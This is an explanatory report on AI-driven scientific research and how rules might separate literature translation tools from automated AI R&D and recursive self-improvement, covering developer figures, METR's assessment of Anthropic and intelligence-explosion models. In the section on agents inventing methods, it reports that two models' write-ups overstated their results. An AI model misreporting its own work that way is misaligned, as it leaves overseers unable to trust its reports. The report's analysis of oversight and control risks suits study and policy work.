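# Regulating AI-driven scientific research and AI tools that translate scientific literature

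## What is AI-driven research, and how does it differ from translating papers?

AI-driven research is scientific work in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do steps that researchers would otherwise do themselves, such as finding and reading earlier papers, choosing what to test, running the test, and writing up the result. In a modest use, a chemist in Brazil might paste a Japanese paper into a chatbot to read it in Portuguese. In the most automated uses, a system can take a research idea, write the software to investigate it, run the experiments, and produce a finished manuscript.

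Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, use their existing models to help build better ones. This use has drawn most of the political attention. If the better models then do more of the work in the next round, progress could speed up, perhaps beyond what anyone can supervise. Some researchers and politicians want to limit this cycle. Anyone designing such limits has to consider that people who have nothing to do with building AI use the same kind of model to translate, search and summarise papers.

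### From a translated page to a finished project

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts systems by how much of the scientific work people still have to do.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations, searches or transformations that someone explicitly requests | Pose the question, form the hypotheses, design the experiments, draw the conclusions |
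| 1 | One bounded task, such as retrieving literature or analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, sometimes including proposals for hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and pass information between steps |
| 3 | Chooses, runs and analyses experiments on a question fixed in advance | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
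| 4 | Poses its own subsidiary questions and pursues them within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery process itself |

Translating a paper is level 0 work. Someone supplies a text and gets the same content back in another form, and the reader makes every decision about what to do with it. Searching and summarising rank slightly higher because the tool has to select what is relevant. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) describes tools that rephrase a search query, group the results and track the citations behind them. From here on, "literature tool" means a tool that translates, searches, summarises or compares existing papers but does no research of its own.

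A tool that only compares papers can sometimes produce a new scientific idea, because some discoveries require no laboratory work. In 1986, Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked the oil to the disease. King treats this as the classic case of a new hypothesis that was already present but unnoticed in the published literature. Newer systems are designed to produce such hypotheses. Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to generate, criticise and rank biomedical hypotheses, and Robin also interprets biological data and updates its hypotheses in response.

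Machines were running their own experiments before modern chatbots existed. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues described in 2009, studied yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, applied a similar cycle to screening possible drugs. Both worked within a narrow domain defined by people, which puts them at about level 3.

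Other systems carry out a whole research project, from question to write-up. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides such a project into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experiment preparation, experiment execution, scientific writing, and production of the finished paper. A 2024 system called The AI Scientist did nearly all of this for machine-learning research and also simulated peer review. King judges its insights largely incremental and closely tied to the code it started from. The first stage of a fully automated project, literature review, is the same work that a literature tool does.

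The levels measure autonomy, not importance or danger. King says a level 3 system may make a major discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, has almost no autonomy, yet it underlies a database of more than 200 million predicted structures. Reliability is also separate from autonomy. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap that uses a shorter scale of "tool", "analyst" and "scientist", identifies the main constraint as the gap between how well systems answer closed questions and how well they do open-ended research. A regulator who knows a system's level on either scale therefore still knows rather little about what it can do or how often it fails.

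### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on very large amounts of text. Because the model alone only produces text, developers surround it with ordinary software to make an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or the controls of a laboratory instrument. The model writes a proposed step, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is complete or the budget runs out.

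Larger systems divide the work among components. In the design Eren and Perez describe, a planner breaks the goal into tasks, other components call the tools, critics check the output, and a shared memory stores past decisions and open questions. The underlying model may well be the same one that translates abstracts in a browser. The two uses differ largely in the surrounding software and what it allows the model to do.

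### Three things people mean by "translate"

Translating a paper, in the everyday sense, means putting it into another human language so that more people can learn what readers of the original already know. Kleidermacher and Zou (2025), in *Science Across Languages*, translated papers from several disciplines into 28 languages while keeping the journals' file format intact. A language model wrote comprehension questions from each original and then answered them from the translation, scoring 95.9% on average.

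People also use "translation" to mean turning technical prose into plain prose, or one field's jargon into another's. The output is still text about existing work. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that science and engineering readers from other disciplines favoured the AI-simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. However, replacing a term such as "NP-hard" (a precise statement about how difficult a problem is for a computer) with a general phrase makes a sentence easier to read but less exact.

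The third meaning, which is different in kind, is turning a paper into code or a procedure that someone can run. *Paper2Code* (2025) presents PaperCoder, which reads a machine-learning paper, plans the structure of a program, analyses what each file must contain, and then writes the files in order. Only 0.81% of the lines needed minor fixes before the code would run. *Paper2Agent* (2025) turns a paper into an agent that carries out the paper's method when a user asks in ordinary language.

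*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes an agent that goes further. It lists a paper's numerical claims as targets, reconstructs the method, runs the computational experiments and compares the new results with the published ones. Across twelve runs on four papers, the agent varied in how it divided a paper into claims and how closely it matched the published numbers. The agent is doing experiments rather than just reading, even though somebody has done those experiments before. A person who can rerun a method can usually go on to change it.

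PaperCoder "translates" machine-learning papers into software that an AI researcher could build on. A rule that exempted "AI translation of scientific papers" without defining "translation" might therefore protect the chemist in Brazil but also exempt some of the work it was meant to restrain.

### Research on AI and research on everything else

When an AI system does AI research, its results can make later systems better at that research. If it finds a more efficient way to train AI models, the next model can be more capable for the same money, and may be better at finding further efficiencies. Chemistry, medicine and most of mathematics have no such direct loop. If an AI system discovers a new antibiotic, patients benefit, but the discovery doesn't make that system or its successor better at discovering antibiotics.

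Research in other fields can still improve AI indirectly. A new material might lead to faster chips, and a theorem might speed up a calculation that training depends on. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, defines AI research and development (R&D) as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". This includes better hardware so far as it contributes to better AI. AI's effects on drug discovery or materials science fall outside the report's main subject. The boundary between AI R&D and other research is therefore blurred in places, but most research falls clearly on one side.

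AI companies delegate a growing share of research work to their own systems, which write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026, calls this AI R&D automation, also known as AI research automation. In some projects the systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

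Toner and colleagues define the term more broadly, as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D". They also cite a small study of AI researchers and engineers that lists "studying other work" among six kinds of task in the job. Together, these imply that an engineer at a frontier developer who asks a chatbot to summarise last week's papers is automating AI research. Such a broad definition suits a workshop surveying the whole subject, but in a statute it would cover literature tools. A lawmaker would therefore need a definition closer to the institute's, which emphasises delegated work, or an even narrower one.

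Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the most automated form of AI-driven research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones, with little or no human work. The AI Security Institute uses the term for a process that needs no human intervention. Borderline cases remain open to argument, and Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, considers how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticizes the word "self". An improvement loop needs a signal that shows whether a change helped, and an automated signal replaces human judgment only on the task for which someone installed it. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reported in September that RSI had not yet arrived, although Anthropic and OpenAI described their training of new models as increasingly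 automated.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The argument starts from a company's ability to run many copies of an AI researcher at once. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and the copies could add the equivalent of millions more.

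Full automation of research and faster progress can occur separately, though people often conflate them. A fully automated laboratory might still advance slowly if each improvement were much harder to find than the one before. Progress could also accelerate considerably while people kept the final say. The AI Security Institute notes that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

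Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at frontier developers often start using new models at work before the public can. The loop can therefore run without a product on sale. A law that applies only after a model's release would miss that stage, and outsiders might not learn how far the automation had gone until its results appeared.

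### From Good's argument to Parliament

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, presented the idea of machines that design better machines in talks in 1962 and 1963. The published version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

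Good argued for building the machine. The paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building it early, and it gives the condition about control only half a sentence. B. V. Bowden had objected on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good conceded that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support this estimate. His argument also leaves open how large each round of improvement would be, which is what most of the modern disagreement is about.

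Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term RSI and the idea of a "seed AI", a first system whose improvements to itself would set off the rest. For decades the discussion stayed mostly among specialists, until companies began to use AI in their own research. Some observers, Toner and colleagues report, took this as evidence that the opening stage of Good's loop had begun, while others saw one more useful tool, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

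In 2026 the argument reached governments. The GovAI paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was published on 28 September and called on heads of government to prepare. The same day, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world was not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion. Legislators introduced bills on the subject that year. On 30 November, the day the AI Security Institute's primer appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that nations must agree that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

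Most of the proposals that have followed target frontier AI development, not translation tools. The two overlap technically because current models use the same general language ability to translate a Portuguese abstract and to write the code for a training experiment. Good came close to this point in 1965, when he remarked that an ultraintelligent machine would need great facility with ordinary language to learn from its instructor, and that people would also call on it to translate. The policy question is whether a government can limit the feedback from AI research into AI capability while people everywhere keep the tools they use to read science.

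## How much research does AI already do?

The largest AI developers report that AI systems now write most of their code and lead a minority of their research work. Outside checks of these figures are rare. The evaluation group METR made the most thorough one at Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. Agents have done far worse in tests where they had to come up with the research idea themselves.

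### What the developers count

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed breakdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development (R&D) the AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company uses its compute (the hardware and processing time that models need). Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

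"Led" refers to a level on an automation scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale, set out by Denain, Kwon and Ho, grades work by how the person and the AI divide it. At "AI leads", the AI does most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that over 90% of Anthropic's work had reached at least "AI collaborates", a lower level. They add that a person can approve work at the "leads" level without understanding it. By definition, every task in the 26% still began with a person's request and ended with a person's approval, which is well short of recursive self-improvement.

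Anthropic's own models did the rating. If they applied the same standard throughout, an error of a few percentage points would hardly matter compared with a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The percentages themselves are less certain, because a model may overestimate how much a related model contributed. People could measure any such bias by grading a sample of the same tasks.

The shares for code are much higher. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's figure was 80% as of June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September it had passed 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

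Anthropic's engineers also contribute far more code than they used to. *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". For the third quarter, the filing gave a multiple of more than 45, measured against 2024. Even allowing for the different baseline, the increase is unlikely to mean that Anthropic's research became several times faster over one summer.

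In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI instead counted finished tasks, looking at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given, up from 23% in March. Success rates depended on the type of work, ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

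These rates depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. They will understate the models' improvement if researchers assign harder tasks as the models get better, and overstate what the agents can do across the whole job if researchers keep back tasks that look hopeless. OpenAI's models also did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's older, more checkable test tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

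In its October findings, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

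Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless he was using the term loosely, because a company whose staff are still involved in 88% of code changes hasn't fully automated the process. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, but DeepMind has published no later figures that would show whether it did.

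### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

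METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence compares how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one number. A ratio of 1 between the two rates would mean the rate had not changed.

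| What METR compared | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

At 1.9 times its former pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one. This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures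 were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason progress had sped up. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other causes played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace had exactly doubled, the simplest reading of that guess is that Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

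AI mainly assisted researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this project or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore examine the claim that progress roughly doubled on one index, but they have to take the explanation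 largely on trust. METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain about it.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and confidential statements. In a report published in August, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a confidential version, where its central estimate was only slightly below two. The company thought it was more likely to have overestimated the speed-up than underestimated it, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

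The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that has doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it in its securities filing. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

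### Disputes over the estimate

Salvaggio mainly objects that benchmarks measure only what fits on a test. A computer can usually mark the answers right or wrong, and companies train models on that same kind of problem. In this training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. This works especially well for code and mathematics. Scores could therefore climb quickly without the models improving at the other things research requires. Salvaggio also complains that METR doesn't report which tests went into its measures.

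Salvaggio also raises the question of motive, because the report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had an obvious reason to welcome an impressive number, but the figure it gave publicly in August was lower than METR's. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR says it took no payment.

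METR had already limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", so it and Salvaggio disagree more about how much the measurement shows than about the measurement itself. On 20 November, METR published more evidence on this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its tests of abilities relevant to AI research. METR's long-running measure, the time horizon, rates tasks by how long they take people and tracks the length of task that models can complete. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment.

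The models were weaker on the judgment tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and staff considered none useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models therefore seem to be improving at hard-to-check work too, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends there to remain difficult to establish.

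Anthropic tested judgment more directly by comparing Claude with human researchers on which step to take next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web describes the score in one place as matching the human's judgment and in another as picking a better step, which would be quite different achievements.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the cause. The argument, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026, starts from an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement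 learning.

According to nostalgebraist, that jump came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. On this account, Anthropic sped up later because it benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

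This would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers, since companies that had sped up in 2024 would already have been moving fast during most of the comparison period. METR also leaves some room for it, accepting that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is then about what kept the pace high in October 2026. METR saw internal evidence on that question, but the evidence isn't public and nostalgebraist didn't see it.

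### When agents have to find the idea

Two tests measured whether agents could do the parts of AI research that are harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

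Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are only weak evidence of whether AI can invent one. As developers train models on more recent papers, this kind of test gets harder to run fairly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design a study to answer each question, carry it out and evaluate the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed both studies and rejected them.

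According to Salvaggio, the agents failed to change course when an approach had clearly stopped working. Kirgis and colleagues say an agent can't acquire the missing skill by "hill-climbing", or making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. No score can show a researcher which hypotheses are worth testing, or when to discard a week's work and start again.

Two questions are a small sample, and the study dates from July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so neither test establishes a lasting limit on what AI can do. The tests also don't contradict METR's finding, because a company can move faster when its people supply the ideas and drop the bad ones while agents do most of the building. This is close to how METR describes Anthropic.

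### Mathematics and a paper without human authors

Agents have had their clearest successes in mathematics, where a computer can often check the whole result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

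Retraction Watch (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a program can check, according to the Xena Project (2026). A mathematician still has to read the argument in the rest.

Some of the problems were major. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science (2026) described a dispute over credit between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a full year.

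Mathematicians had already stated these problems, and anyone could recognise a correct answer, so an agent working on them avoids much of what went wrong in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But the agent still has to find the idea for the proof, so the mathematical results are evidence against any simple claim that AI can only do routine work.

The AI Scientist automates machine-learning research. Its developers, who include researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, described it in *Nature* in March 2026. With the organisers' agreement, they had submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. Human reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

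Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences, and two of the three manuscripts still fell short. The experiment shows that a system can sometimes produce a paper that passes for modest human work, but not how much anyone learned from the paper, which is closer to what authors had to judge in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Why code, tasks and speed are different quantities

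The share of code that AI writes can approach 100% without research getting faster, if people spend the time they save checking the code or if everyone is waiting for experiments to finish. DeepMind's October report describes a company where AI wrote most of the production code but progress did not speed up.

With some assumptions, we can learn a little more from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more a researcher there could get done overall. Coding is only part of the job, so the overall increase must be less than eightfold. Using standard economic models, and assuming that each line was as useful and concise as before, Kwa calculated a more than twofold increase from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

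In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that workers reported a median speedup of three times with AI tools, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Someone who finishes three analyses in the time one used to take may find the second and third less worth doing. METR also gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

Task success rates don't measure how much the completed tasks mattered. An agent could succeed at nine out of ten tasks and still not advance the project if the remaining work depended on the tenth.

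Because progress depends on computing power as well as people's work, doubling its speed would require a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra estimates that better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. A model's capability comes from the compute used to train it and from methods that get more out of that compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, methods must add three, which is three times their earlier rate. With somewhat different starting shares the answer is about 2.5, and Cotra's range allows for other uncertainties.

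Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, discovering methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar figure of around twelve.

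That agreement is weaker support than it looks. People's impressions of their own speed are unreliable, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and compute. If labour had half the weight of experiment compute, discovering methods twice as fast would require eight times the labour instead of four, and three times as fast would require twenty-seven.

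## Could automating AI research make AI progress speed itself up?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, which is consistent with two outcomes. Progress might settle at the new pace, or each generation of models might bring the next one sooner, so that the pace keeps rising even if the company adds no staff or hardware. Simple mathematical models can show which to expect, given a few numbers about how research works, but current estimates of those numbers fall on both sides of the threshold between the two outcomes. The biggest unknown is how far extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute to run experiments.

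### How the loop works

If a company's AI systems could do everything its AI researchers do, the company could use part of a fixed stock of chips to run many copies of its best model as researchers. When the copies found better software, such as a more efficient training method, the company could run more copies on the same chips or train a more capable model with the same compute. Either way, it would have more research labour for the next improvement.

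GovAI focuses on the software feedback loop because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, while better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

GovAI bases its figure of millions of extra researchers on the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) that OpenAI's chips can generate, which is about 10 trillion a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. GovAI allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

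A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency (A) is how much a company gets out of its compute, so when A doubles, half the compute gives the same result.

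If R is the total research effort so far, A grows as R to the power r. Suppose r is 1.5. For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, so each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much new work as the one before. But the number of AI researchers doubles each time A does, so each doubling takes only about 0.79 times as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

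The table shows what follows for three values of r if the first doubling takes four months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.4 months | 4 months | 3.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 13 months | 4 months | 1.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 58 months | 4 months | 0.5 months |
| All ten doublings | 214 months | 40 months | 17.5 months |

If r is 1.5, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If r is 0.7, AI keeps improving but the feedback weakens. Each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take nearly 18 years.

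In the fast case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 19.4 months. The formula therefore predicts infinite efficiency before the end of month 20, which is impossible, so it must fail at some point before then. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a formula can still describe a process well for a while, as exponential growth describes an animal population until overcrowding sets in.

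How far progress could speed up depends on how much efficiency can still improve before the formula fails. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the research organisation Forethought assumes that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, or at least a millionfold. Ten doublings are only about a thousandfold improvement, so if Forethought's assumption is right, the tenfold speed-up would come well before the limit.

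### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns are the best-studied factor that could slow this feedback loop. GovAI notes that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more research labour. An r above 1 would mean that AI labour grew fast enough to outweigh this effect.

GovAI takes its values for r from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using published research as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields start below 1 and end above 2, so those data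 are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

To work out the speed of an explosion, GovAI treats r as λ divided by β, where λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. Developers would then need only about five weeks for improvements that take them a year now.

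The 17-month estimate depends on some generous inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. In the standard model that Ord describes, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

The timing also depends on the initial rate of progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that training efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year. GovAI's initial doubling time of 4.5 months is near the fast end of that range. At threefold a year, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months and the 17 months become 29. These changes affect the date, but whether progress speeds up depends only on whether r is above 1.

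That is hard to establish from publications. For example, language-model developers use residual connections, a design feature inspired largely by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work. Ho and Whitfill think a wider count might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies.

GovAI describes a bias in the other direction. Compute and software improved together over the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have needed bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r could be lower than the historical estimates.

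Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from company data instead of publications. They combined OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending with an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. This gave an r of about 0.96, so a change of method is enough to move the estimate across the threshold of 1.

### Whether labour can replace compute

GovAI's 17-month calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, so if a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait for compute. But they could also think harder about which experiments to run and learn more from each.

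Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can keep making up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually caps the rate of research, however much labour the company adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and employees substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes.

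Their answer depends on how they measured compute. When they counted raw computation, the elasticity was 2.58, which is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion. When they counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models, it was about zero, which would mean extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Raw computation had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that an experiment near their size had become more expensive relative to wages.

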